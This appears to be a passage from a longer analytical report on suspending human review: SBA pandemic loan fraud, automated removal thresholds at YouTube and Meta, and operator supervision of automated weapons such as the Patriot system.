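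Suppose 1,000 applications, 50 of them fraudulent, are approved in batches, and another 1,000, 500 of them fraudulent, go to reviewers. Reviewers who never make a mistake will approve 500. Reviewers who toss a coin will also approve about 500, but about half of those will be fraudulent. In both cases the approval rate is 100 per cent for the batches and about 50 per cent for manual review, even though the first group of reviewers stops all the fraud it sees and the second stops only about half.

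Reviewers can also refuse applications for reasons unrelated to fraud. Turning down an honest applicant over a missing document lowers the approval rate without preventing any fraud. To measure what it was losing by approving applications in batches, the SBA could have put a few thousand randomly chosen batch files, unmarked, into the reviewers' normal work and recorded how many they refused and why.

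### Reviewers with orders to approve

Sending an application to a loan officer did not guarantee a serious review. The SBA hired thousands of people in a hurry, many with little or no lending experience. A single contract reviewer told the Select Subcommittee that hours of training rarely, if ever, mentioned fraud, and that staff treated the target of four files an hour as a quota.

The written instructions are stronger evidence. In a guide dated 15 May 2020, the SBA told loan officers to "Approve" applications that had failed online identity verification. The same instruction applied when the owner's details were inconsistent or records listed the owner as dead. Extra time would not have helped, because loan officers had no power to act on the problems they could already see.

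SBA staff regarded identity theft as a particularly important source of fraud. Before the agency changed the guide in June to require a government identity document, it had approved more than 1.3 million applications worth over $90 billion. Most of those applications probably had no identity warning, so the $90 billion does not measure the damage.

Manual review was more than a formality, however. Staff refused more than half of the applications they received, so they must have used discretion, or at least applied some rules, on other matters. The guide took away their power over one of the most important kinds of warning.

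Much of the suspicious lending would also have been hard to spot by reading files one at a time. Up to the end of July 2020, SBA OIG found $62.7 billion in loans to applicants who shared an internet address, email address, bank account or business address with at least one other borrower. The largest such group had 245 loans. Each application might look reasonable on its own, and a loan officer who sees one of the 245 will probably never see the rest. A computer can find duplicates much more easily, so here the SBA needed better automation more than extra reviewers.

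Sharing an address doesn't prove fraud, since relatives may run separate businesses from one house and an accountant may apply for several clients. SBA managers disagreed with the inspector general's findings for a similar reason, saying there was too little evidence that the money had gone to ineligible businesses. Even so, the agency began to make most of the changes the inspector general had recommended.

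### Restoring the checks

The SBA brought its checks back over about a year, as GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) and the Select Subcommittee's report describe.

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Reviewers had to ask for identity documents after certain warnings, and new teams began to examine suspected fraud |
| August 2020 | Batch approval ended, and staff began to review every application before approving it |
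| April 2021 | The SBA began to check tax records and the Treasury's "Do Not Pay" lists, and to search for duplicates across all its loans |
| Summer 2021 | A new tool checked applicants' criminal history |

By mid-2021, when the full process was in place, the SBA had approved about 97 per cent of the loans and paid out more than $210 billion of an eventual $385 billion, or about 55 per cent. The percentages differ because the SBA later increased many existing loans, so much of the remaining $175 billion probably went to people who had already borrowed. Some borrowers whose first application nobody had read may therefore have faced a proper check when they asked for more money.

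It is hard to tell how much the new checks achieved. The Select Subcommittee noted that 111 of the 117 fraud prosecutions up to May 2022 concerned applications from the first five months, and took this as evidence that the early failures had allowed the fraud and the later controls had reduced it.

But about 85 per cent of all the loans had been approved by August 2020. If fraud had been equally common throughout, roughly 99 of the 117 cases would have come from loans approved by then. Prosecutions also lag behind the crime, because investigators have to find the fraud, trace the money and persuade a prosecutor to bring charges. By May 2022, they had had only a few months to catch someone who cheated in late 2021. The later checks may well have worked, but a gap of about a dozen cases is weak evidence that they did.

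Some fraud got past staff. In December 2021 an applicant whom GAO does not name received $346,600 for a non-profit organisation, using invented accounts. The system had flagged the application, partly because the SBA could not find the necessary tax records. Staff discussed the warnings with the applicant, accepted further documents and paid. The applicant spent most of the money on personal items, including a holiday and two vehicles, and went to prison for 21 months.

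This reviewer had a warning, the power to refuse and enough time to ask questions, but still made the wrong decision. GAO chose the case to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often this happened. The inspector general also examined ten payments made after the tax check began and found that four should not have gone out. Ten payments are far too few for a reliable error rate, but they do show that reinstating human review did not by itself restore accuracy.

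### How much of it was fraud

In June 2023 the inspector general estimated that more than $136 billion of the disaster loans and grants was potentially fraudulent, according to CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans*. That is about a third of what the programme paid out. The estimate for the Paycheck Protection Program, a separate scheme of government-guaranteed bank loans, was $64 billion.

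The SBA disputed these numbers and published its own estimate of about $36 billion in likely fraud across the two programmes, less than a fifth of the inspector general's $200 billion.

The estimates differ partly because the inspector general counted "potentially" fraudulent loans, while the SBA counted "likely" fraudulent ones. The inspector general's figure will therefore include some honest borrowers. The SBA based its lower figure on its own screening and human reviews, so it would have left out any fraud that those reviews missed. It also had a reason to prefer a low number, since it had approved the loans. The true figure could lie between the two, but neither is reliable enough to treat as a measurement.

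The totals also don't show how much fraud the suspension of review caused. They cover both batched and individually reviewed loans, and they include fraud that careful staff would have missed. Even if the $136 billion figure were exactly right, the batches could account for a large or fairly small part of it. To estimate that amount, the SBA would need to compare fraud rates in the two groups and adjust for the software having put safer-looking applications in the batches.

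Most of the evidence on the batches comes from the Select Subcommittee's staff report, which may be partisan. Its account of how the batches worked is fairly reliable, because it draws on emails, the memo and an SBA director's statement, and because GAO and the inspector general had separately criticised batch approval. Both described "little to no" review rather than none. The staff report is less reliable on causes. For example, it credits the Biden administration with checking tax records, which the previous administration could not have done freely while the CARES Act restriction was in force.

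### What the speed bought

By 31 July 2020 the SBA had approved 3.2 million pandemic loans worth $169.3 billion and paid 5.8 million grants worth $20 billion. From its foundation in 1953 until the pandemic, it had approved 2.2 million disaster loans worth $66.7 billion. If the inspector general's estimate is right, about two thirds of the programme's money went to applicants he did not suspect, many of whom had lost most of their customers in a single month.

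This may not have depended entirely on skipping review. Reading 1.6 million files at 15 minutes each would have taken 400,000 hours, little more than a week's work for the roughly 8,000 loan officers, team leaders and support staff the SBA eventually had. If only 3,500 of them could review files, it would have taken about three weeks. At an hour per file, the work would have taken four times as long.

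The SBA did not have those 8,000 people in April 2020, when businesses most needed the money, so the delay would have been even longer at first. Batching also helped applicants who weren't in a batch by removing more than a million files from the queue ahead of them.

The loans were so large, though, that by the break-even calculation, saving a little time could not justify many mistakes. The average loan was about $53,000. If a careful reviewer would have stopped one bad loan in 50, and the SBA could recover nothing from it, review would have saved about $1,000 per application, and was worthwhile if the delay cost each applicant less than that. A restaurant with no income and rent to pay could easily lose more than $1,000 in three weeks, but a business that could wait until the autumn probably would not.

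The SBA lacked trained people more than money. It paid its contractor about $41 per application for a check that took less than a second. A 15-minute review by a loan officer earning $164 an hour would have cost about the same. In 2018 the agency had foreseen a surge, and it could have spent some of that money on training reserve reviewers, but it would have had to do so before March 2020.

The SBA could also have used the small grants to give its staff more time to read loan applications. A business that had received $10,000 within days could have waited longer for a loan decision, and a mistaken grant would have cost the government much less than a mistaken loan. The rules allowed grants of $1,000 per employee, but the inspector general found that the SBA had overpaid sole traders and independent contractors by about $4.5 billion. Software could have enforced that limit without delaying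 payments.

### Why the money is hard to get back

An agency can restore a deleted post or reopen a frozen account, but it can't reverse a payment that someone has withdrawn and spent. A court can order a fraudster to repay the money, as one did for $346,600 in the case of the fake non-profit, but the fraudster may not have it. By May 2022 the 117 prosecutions for fraud in the loan programme covered at least $45 million, about 0.03 per cent of the inspector general's later estimate.

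Other methods recovered much more. In June 2023 the inspector general reported that nearly $30 billion from the two programmes had come back through seizures and returned funds. That total may include loans that honest borrowers returned because they didn't need them, so it can't be used to calculate a recovery rate for fraud.

When someone borrows under a stolen identity, the name and address the SBA has for the borrower belong to the victim. The agency referred more than 112,000 loans and 98,000 grants to its inspector general because of identity theft complaints. By January 2021, more than 150,000 loan statements had also come back in the post because of wrong or fraudulent addresses. Trying to collect an identity-theft loan in the usual way would harm someone who never applied, so the SBA first has to identify the victims and release them from the debt.

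The agency may also learn about a bad payment very late. Most borrowers did not have to start repaying until 2022 or later, so missed instalments could not reveal fraud in the first two years. A missed instalment after that may only mean that an honest business has failed. The grants don't have to be repaid, so they produce no missed instalments at all.

Suspicious cases then have to wait for a second group of people to review them. The SBA sent its inspector general almost three million referrals, of which about 520,000 concerned money it had already paid. The inspector general's staff told GAO that they could not act on about two million referrals because they were duplicates, had wrong information or did not contain enough to investigate. Reviewing cases afterwards was a larger and more difficult job than the human review the SBA had skipped in 2020. In 2022 Congress gave prosecutors more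 time by extending the limit for bringing fraud cases from five years to ten, but the money can still disappear in the meantime.

The Paycheck Protection Program was easier to check afterwards. Borrowers had to apply again to have their loans forgiven, which gave them a reason to submit documents. The SBA also ran 5.1 million early loans through new automated checks after the money had gone out, and about two million produced at least one warning. It then used a machine-learning model to clear batches of flagged loans that seemed low-risk, so some of this later review was automated too.

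The SBA could not compare the early disaster loan applications with tax records afterward. Officials told GAO that this would have required each borrower's permission, which the agency had not obtained when people applied. An agency that plans to check applications after paying should ask for that permission on the application form, while applicants still have a reason to agree.

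## Setting the threshold when the system acts alone: content moderation in 2020 and 2023

In spring 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent their content reviewers home. Their software could delete a post without a person's approval, so each company had to choose between deleting too much and leaving too much up. A company makes that choice largely by setting the threshold at which its software deletes a post.

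### What a lower threshold does

Suppose a platform's software gives each new post a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break the rules. These invented figures cover a million posts:

| Score | Posts | Break the rules | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or more | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 |
| 80 to 94 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 500 |
| 60 to 79 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| Below 60 | 982,000 | 3,000 | 979,000 |

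In normal times the software removes every post that scores 95 or more, and reviewers check the 8,000 posts that score between 60 and 94. Suppose the reviewers remove 90 per cent of the bad posts they see and 10 per cent of the allowed ones. The next table compares this arrangement with three that have no reviewers.

| Arrangement | Missed cases | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 95, reviewers check 60 to 94 | 3,630 | 370 |
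| Threshold of 95, no reviewers | 9,300 | 200 |
| Threshold of 80, no reviewers | 5,800 | 700 |
| Threshold of 60, no reviewers | 3,000 | 1,900 |

If the reviewers leave and the threshold stays at 95, missed cases more than double. Lowering the threshold to 80 prevents 3,500 of them but causes 500 more wrongful removals, a ratio of seven to one. Lowering it again, to 60, prevents another 2,800 but causes another 1,200 wrongful removals, a ratio of little more than two to one. The ratio falls at each step because posts with lower scores are less likely to break the rules.

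Reviewers can do better than the software because they read the post. They can delete one post that scores 70 and keep another with the same score, while the software has to treat both alike. Without reviewers, the platform can bring missed cases back to roughly the normal level only by making about five times as many wrongful removals.

The best threshold for software acting alone depends on how much harm each error does. If *p* is the chance that a post breaks the rules, *m* the harm of leaving up a bad post and *w* the harm of removing a good one, removal does less harm on average when:

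*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *w*, or *p* > *w* ÷ (*w* + *m*)

If wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving one up are equally harmful, the software should remove any post that is more likely than not to break the rules. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, the threshold should be 80 per cent. A threshold of 95 per cent makes sense only if a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad, which few platforms would claim. Platforms can set it that high in normal times because human reviewers handle the doubtful posts. Without reviewers, the same threshold is often too high, so a company that lowers it in an emergency may be doing the right thing.

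The formula is valid only if a post with a score of 80 has an 80 per cent chance of breaking the rules. That can stop being true in a crisis, when people post things the software has rarely processed. If half the posts scoring between 80 and 94 were news reports about violence, lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 would prevent 2,000 missed cases and cause 2,000 wrongful removals. The platform might not notice for weeks, because it normally learns how accurate its scores are from reviewers' decisions on borderline posts.

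### YouTube chooses to remove too much

YouTube's software normally sends most of the videos it flags to reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. The software removes a video by itself only when a violation is nearly certain, as with spam or copies of videos that reviewers have already banned, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

With few reviewers left, YouTube let its software remove many more videos without review, knowing that some would be innocent, rather than remove only what the reviewers had time to check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that the company accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Under the formula, a lower threshold makes sense in those areas because a missed case can do terrible harm. But the extra removals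 also included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

The table combines removal counts from Tubefilter, a trade news site, with appeal figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020). The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
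| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals were about 1.9 times the first-quarter figure, not "more than double" as YouTube described them. The first-quarter figure was also unusually low. Removals were only 27 per cent higher than in the same months of 2019, for which Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives a total of 8,988,500.

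### Why appeals don't give the error rate

These figures show neither that half of YouTube's removals were wrong nor that only 1.4 per cent were.

The 50 per cent figure covers only removals that were appealed. Somebody whose cookery video has disappeared has a good reason to appeal, while a spammer will probably just upload again. Appealed removals therefore tend to include a higher share of mistakes than removals in general, so 50 per cent is likely to be much too high as an estimate of the overall error rate.

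The 1.4 per cent figure is based on counting every removal that nobody appealed as correct. Nobody appealed more than 97 per cent of removals, and some of those uploaders will have been innocent people who didn't notice the removal, didn't understand the appeals process or didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble. If the staff who reinstated videos were right to do so, at least 1.4 per cent of removals were wrong.

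If 5 per cent of the unappealed removals were wrong, YouTube wrongly removed about 715,000 videos, or 6.3 per cent of the total. The real figure could be higher, because reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos a quarter. If reviewers would have cleared 2 million of the videos removed that spring, the error rate was at least 17.5 per cent. YouTube did not say how many of that spring's removals its software made.

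The doubling of the appeal success rate is better evidence because it compares one set of appeals with another. It suggests that removals became less accurate, as YouTube had expected. Uploaders appealed against almost the same share of removals as before, so a manager watching only the appeal rate would have seen little change.

One of YouTube's safeguards may have reduced the number of appeals. Normally, one "strike" stops a channel from posting for a week, and a channel that gets three within 90 days loses its account. YouTube stopped giving strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. This made wrongful removals less harmful, but it also gave uploaders less reason to appeal.

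Appeals by uploaders also provide no information about violating videos that the system missed. To estimate these misses, YouTube has reviewers check a sample of the videos people watch. For about four weeks in March and April 2020, it had too few reviewers to check the whole sample, so Google warns that some of the data may not be representative. Reviewing a similar random sample of removed videos would have measured wrongful removals far better than appeals did.

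As a remedy, though, appeals used reviewers' time well. YouTube expected more appeals and assigned extra resources to handle them quickly, but it did not say how many staff were involved. It received one appeal for every 35 removals, so reviewing every appeal took a small fraction of the work of reviewing every removal, and half of the appeal reviews corrected a mistake.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. He said machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", and that people were especially important for reviewing hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. The company planned to send the returning reviewers first to the areas where they would make the most difference. YouTube had roughly 10,000 reviewers in all, but Tubefilter's report does not give the number who had returned.

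### Facebook and Instagram remove too little of the most harmful material

Facebook (now Meta), which also owned Instagram, sent its reviewers home in March 2020. Its results on hate speech were similar to YouTube's. It acted against 22.5 million items on Facebook between April and June, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter. But Guy Rosen (2020), the executive responsible for this work, acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on both services, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram.

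Facebook's action on suicide and self-injury content reportedly fell by nearly half, from 1.7 million items to 911,000, though Rosen's summary gives only the direction of the change. In an August press call, Rosen explained why the software could not fill the gap by itself (Facebook, 2020). These decisions often need judgement, and reviewers could hardly look at such graphic images at home with their families around them. When a reviewer does make a decision, the software also applies it to identical or nearly identical posts, so losing one reviewer can mean losing many removals.

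Most reviewers were working online again by August, but many still could not see the material that most needed human review. An agency that counts only how many reviewers have returned could similarly overestimate its capacity for review if those staff can't open sensitive files from home.

Facebook tried to use its remaining reviewers well by having software rank posts by how severe they seemed, whether a person or a program had flagged them. Live videos and posts that suggested an imminent suicide went near the top. But a post that the software failed to recognise as dangerous would be far down the queue.

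By autumn, much of the lost enforcement had returned. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, gives these counts of items acted on:

| | April to June 2020 | July to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
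| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 15 million | 19.2 million |
| Facebook: bullying and harassment | 2.4 million | 3.5 million |

The number of suicide and self-injury posts that Instagram acted on rose almost fivefold in one quarter. Posting of such material is unlikely to have grown that quickly, so Instagram had probably missed much of it in the spring. Some of the recovery came from better software and some from returning reviewers, and the counts don't show how much came from each. Facebook had also stopped estimating how often users saw violent images or nudity that broke its rules, because it prioritized removing harmful posts over measurement. It therefore had no good estimate of missed cases in those categories for the months when it had the fewest reviewers.

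### Closed appeals at Facebook

YouTube had put more people on appeals, but Facebook often stopped offering appeals. Facebook users could still click to say they disagreed with a removal. Staff looked at these responses in bulk to find likely problems, and restored posts where they thought it appropriate.

This can work well when the software repeats a mistake thousands of times, for example by deleting a harmless picture that many people have shared. It is much less likely to help someone whose unusual post needs a person to read it. The published number of appeals also became useless as a sign of accuracy, because it fell when Facebook closed the appeals.

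One user who was denied an appeal this way had shared a video interview with a Sikh professor, adding that an Indian nationalist organisation was threatening to kill Sikhs. A human reviewer removed the post, and Facebook restricted the user's account. The company then said it could not review the appeal because Covid had reduced its capacity, according to Glamsham's *FB Oversight Board overturns move to purge post on Sikhs in India*. Since a person had made the original mistake, closing appeals removes a protection against human error as well as software error.

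The user took the case to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but does not run. The Board's decisions about individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not. After the Board chose the case, Facebook admitted its mistake and restored the post. In April 2021 the Board told Facebook to return human review and human appeals to their pre-pandemic levels as soon as it safely could. A month later, the company replied in *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India* that it was still working on this, 14 months after sending its reviewers home.

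### Israel and Gaza, October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 240 hostages. Israel responded with a military campaign that had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December. Users posted exceptional amounts of violent material, and Meta lowered the thresholds at which its software removed posts in every language from Israel and Gaza.

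The lower thresholds applied to violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying and harassment. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was putting safety first. It wanted to catch posts that the software would otherwise have missed, or that Meta had too few people to review. When the Board announced its first two decisions on the conflict, it said the lower thresholds also increased the risk of removing posts that broke no rule.

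The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) concerns one such removal. In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video that seemed to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital, with dead and injured people, including children. In the caption, the user blamed the Israeli army. Meta's software removed the video as too graphic. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal because it had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

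An appeal decided by the same software can correct almost nothing. If the software cannot recognize a video as evidence of suffering in a war, scoring it again will not help. In the EU, deciding a complaint solely by machine would also conflict with the Digital Services Act.

After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not be sure that it showed internal organs, which its rules banned. Meta added that even if it did, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. Meta then restored the video.

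The case is limited evidence against lower thresholds, because if the software's confidence score really was high, it might have removed the video at the old threshold too. The Board said only that the lower threshold "may have" made the problem worse. The software also did not seem able to add a warning screen when someone shared graphic images to condemn violence. A higher threshold would not have changed that, but a reviewer who knew about the exception could at least have passed the video to someone with the power to apply it.

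In a second case, Meta rationed its reviewers. At first it removed all videos that showed Hamas taking identifiable hostages, to protect the hostages' dignity and stop people from using the footage to celebrate the attack. Families then began to share such videos to ask for help. Around 20 October, Meta began allowing them for such purposes, but only from accounts in its "cross-check" programme, which guarantees certain users an extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, when it decided it had enough capacity.

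The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) accepts the original ban but finds that Meta should have changed it sooner. Meta's caution is understandable, because someone has to judge why a user is sharing a hostage video. But for almost four weeks the exception to the ban depended on who the user was, so a hostage's little-known relative had less freedom to post than a well-known user.

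Meta also withheld strikes when its software removed a copy of a video that staff had already banned. The Board thought this useful but insufficient, because the public still could not see the video even though the user kept the account.

The Board agreed that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, but it did not think that safety justified removing graphic posts meant to condemn or raise awareness of possible war crimes. It blamed the hospital error on insufficient human oversight. It also asked Meta to preserve such material for longer than its usual year, because investigators might need it as evidence.

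Meta called the change temporary, but by 11 December, just over nine weeks after the attack, it had still not restored the old thresholds. The Board noted that in the first days terrorists had been using social media to broadcast atrocities, whereas by November the main difficulty in Gaza was getting information out. With a fixed end date, Meta would at least have had to decide whether the original reason still applied.

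Two cases can't show how many posts the lower thresholds wrongly removed, especially since the Board picks cases because they raise important issues. The Board had already asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share reversed after human review. In December it urged Meta to make more progress on this.

### Automation in more recent crises

Although Meta had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, a set of extra measures for emergencies, its software used the same models and thresholds as before during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. This avoided the wrongful removals that lower thresholds cause, but there were still too few people to check what the software flagged.

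On 15 June a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of the northern Israeli city of Haifa in ruins. Judging by its view count, more than 700,000 people or accounts may have seen it. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's software never ranked it high enough to reach a reviewer. Another system sent it to outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they did not check it because Meta flags far more posts than they can handle.

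Meta could have added a label warning that the video was AI-generated and likely to mislead, but only its in-house policy staff can apply that label. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), nobody passed the video to those staff until the Board took the case, and by then they thought a label would come too late to matter. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied one. The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war* (2026) reports that the Board issued its decision on 10 March 2026, during another war with Iran.

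Besides setting a threshold for removing posts, Meta has to decide how high a report must rank before a person sees it. If the number of reports doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, more reports will go unread even though nobody has changed a threshold. An organisation can therefore suspend part of its human review without deciding to.

The Board has found similar gaps outside emergencies. In September 2026 it ruled on a fake video that ridiculed a Muslim health campaigner. Meta had automatically closed both the report about the video and the appeal, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The Board recommended that Meta move reports up the queue when there are signs of AI manipulation. Meta agreed to remove the video and another that attributed invented remarks about refugees to a Scottish councillor, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board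 blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* (2026).

Users make the same complaint about account bans. More than 750 people and organisations sent usable comments to the Oversight Board for *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, a case it decided in June 2026. Many said that Meta seemed to have closed their accounts automatically and rejected their appeals without any human involvement. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments have the same bias as YouTube's appeals and can't show how common such mistakes are. The ban in this case was correct, because the user had posted violent threats against a journalist, but Meta's staff found the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board asked platforms to prioritise human review of appeals in borderline cases.

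Wrongful removals have continued too. In October 2026 the Board criticised Meta for removing posts connected with the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump and Brazil's election. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical faults, while critics complained of suppression. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a fault from a deliberate choice unless Meta can show, for each removal, the score, the threshold in force that day and whether a person looked at the post.

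## AI systems in war and cyberattacks

Some military and cyber systems act by themselves while a person watches and can stop them, because some attacks are over before anyone could examine them. An organisation can hire more loan officers or content reviewers when they fall behind, but extra operators can't complete a two-minute check on a missile that will land in 40 seconds.

### How supervised air defence works

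Armies used this arrangement for air defence long before modern AI. The Patriot, a US system that fires interceptors at incoming missiles and aircraft, detects an object by radar. Its software compares the object's speed, height and path with those of known threats and sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer with a code. The system then ranks the threats and assigns interceptors to them.

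The Patriot missile system needs an operator's approval to launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it launches unless the operator stops it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself as "operator-supervised" if the operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who has time to look at each target can review it, but when 20 symbols appear at once, the operator can only watch the system.

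Mass attacks are the standard reason for automatic mode, and an invented example shows why. A missile that travels at 1,500 metres a second and first appears on radar 60 kilometres away will arrive in 40 seconds. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the operator has 20 seconds to decide, which is enough to check two missiles at ten seconds each. If 20 missiles arrive together, one operator can't check the other 18. Ten operators could check them all, provided they divide the targets without confusion. But if the missiles first appear 30 kilometres away, the interceptors have to launch at once, and adding operators wouldn't help because none of them would have time to check a target.

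Drones are more of a staffing problem, because many fly slowly enough to leave minutes for a decision. In October 2025, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That averages about 170 drones a day, but an attacker can save them up and send them in waves. A defender could keep human approval for distant drones and use automatic mode only for fast missiles and drones about to hit something.

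### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missile systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, Fox News reported.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main problems: the equipment for telling friend from foe worked badly, Patriot batteries couldn't combine their own radar picture with data from other sensors, and the Patriot had too much autonomy. According to SpaceNews, the Board said troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The operators had learned to trust the software and ran it in a largely automatic way that suited heavy missile attacks.

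The batteries were following an emergency procedure meant for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq launched none. Only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriots protected, and Patriots engaged all nine, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. Coalition aircraft, meanwhile, flew about 41,000 missions.

Patriots fired on at least 11 targets, the nine missiles and the two aircraft, so up to 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. Measured against all 41,000 missions, the rate was only one aircraft in 20,500, mainly because almost everything in the sky was friendly. A system that rarely encounters an enemy needs an extremely low rate of false alarms, or a large share of what it shoots at will be on its own side.

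A British military inquiry in 2004 found that the Patriot's software had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radar missile heading towards the battery. The battery got no answer to its friend-or-foe query, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. The crew made the decision, but nearly all their information came from the system that had made the mistake. In the navy fighter's case, the battery was in automatic mode. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes how it fired when the crew made the launchers ready, although they had not meant to fire yet.

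The two cases suggest that giving operators a bigger role helps only if they also get a second source of information, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board wrote that the weakness behind the shootings was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it. An organisation should fix known faults before letting a system act without review, because its reviewers may be the only reason those faults haven't done much harm.

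### What US policy allows

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that this judgment can consist of assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

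The directive instead decides which weapons need approval from senior officials:

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against urgent or mass attacks | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles | No |
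| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, by three officials before development and again before use |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the weapon may attack only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The limit is sensible, but equipment can have people inside it. If a military aircraft counts as materiel, the limit would not have protected the aircrew in 2003.

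The first four rows work like Northern Ireland's list of offences, and the last works like its certificates. The directive improves on a simple list by requiring the department to document why a weapon falls within an exemption. It also requires a new review if an approved weapon's software, targets or surroundings change substantially.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", and the paragraph on waivers sets no time limit. A waiver does not lift the testing rules or the requirement to allow for human judgement. In an emergency, the weapon can therefore go without senior officials' approval, but the waiver does not by itself remove the operator who supervises it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which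 has played an active role in using armed drones.

"Appropriate levels" of human judgment has no agreed definition. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the United States called the phrase deliberately flexible in 2016, because the right level depends on the situation. This flexibility is reasonable, since ten seconds of review may be plenty before intercepting a ballistic missile but far too little before striking a house. But it also means that outsiders can hardly ever show that the level was inappropriate.

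The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though it may change soon.

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 more than 120 countries discussed one in Geneva, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia objected. The talks require unanimous agreement, so the countries gave themselves two more years, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

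### AI and the choice of targets

Software can also suggest targets to people without controlling a weapon. It might compare drone footage, intercepted calls and satellite images, and mark a building as a likely command post. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, and it is unclear whether such software counts as one. CSIS argues that software should count if it can select and attack targets without a person, because the important decision is then made in the software, not in the drone that carries it out.

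Officials have confirmed fairly little. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that today "a human initiates actions" and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

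The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about the future and the official was talking about the present. Neither covers how long people spend checking a target. Someone with five seconds to accept a suggestion is technically in the loop, but would be reviewing it in name only.

Mother Jones writes that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the Pentagon has used AI tools in the US-Israeli war against Iran. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, quoted anonymous intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person that an AI system called Lavender had marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently. Outsiders have had little chance to check either account.

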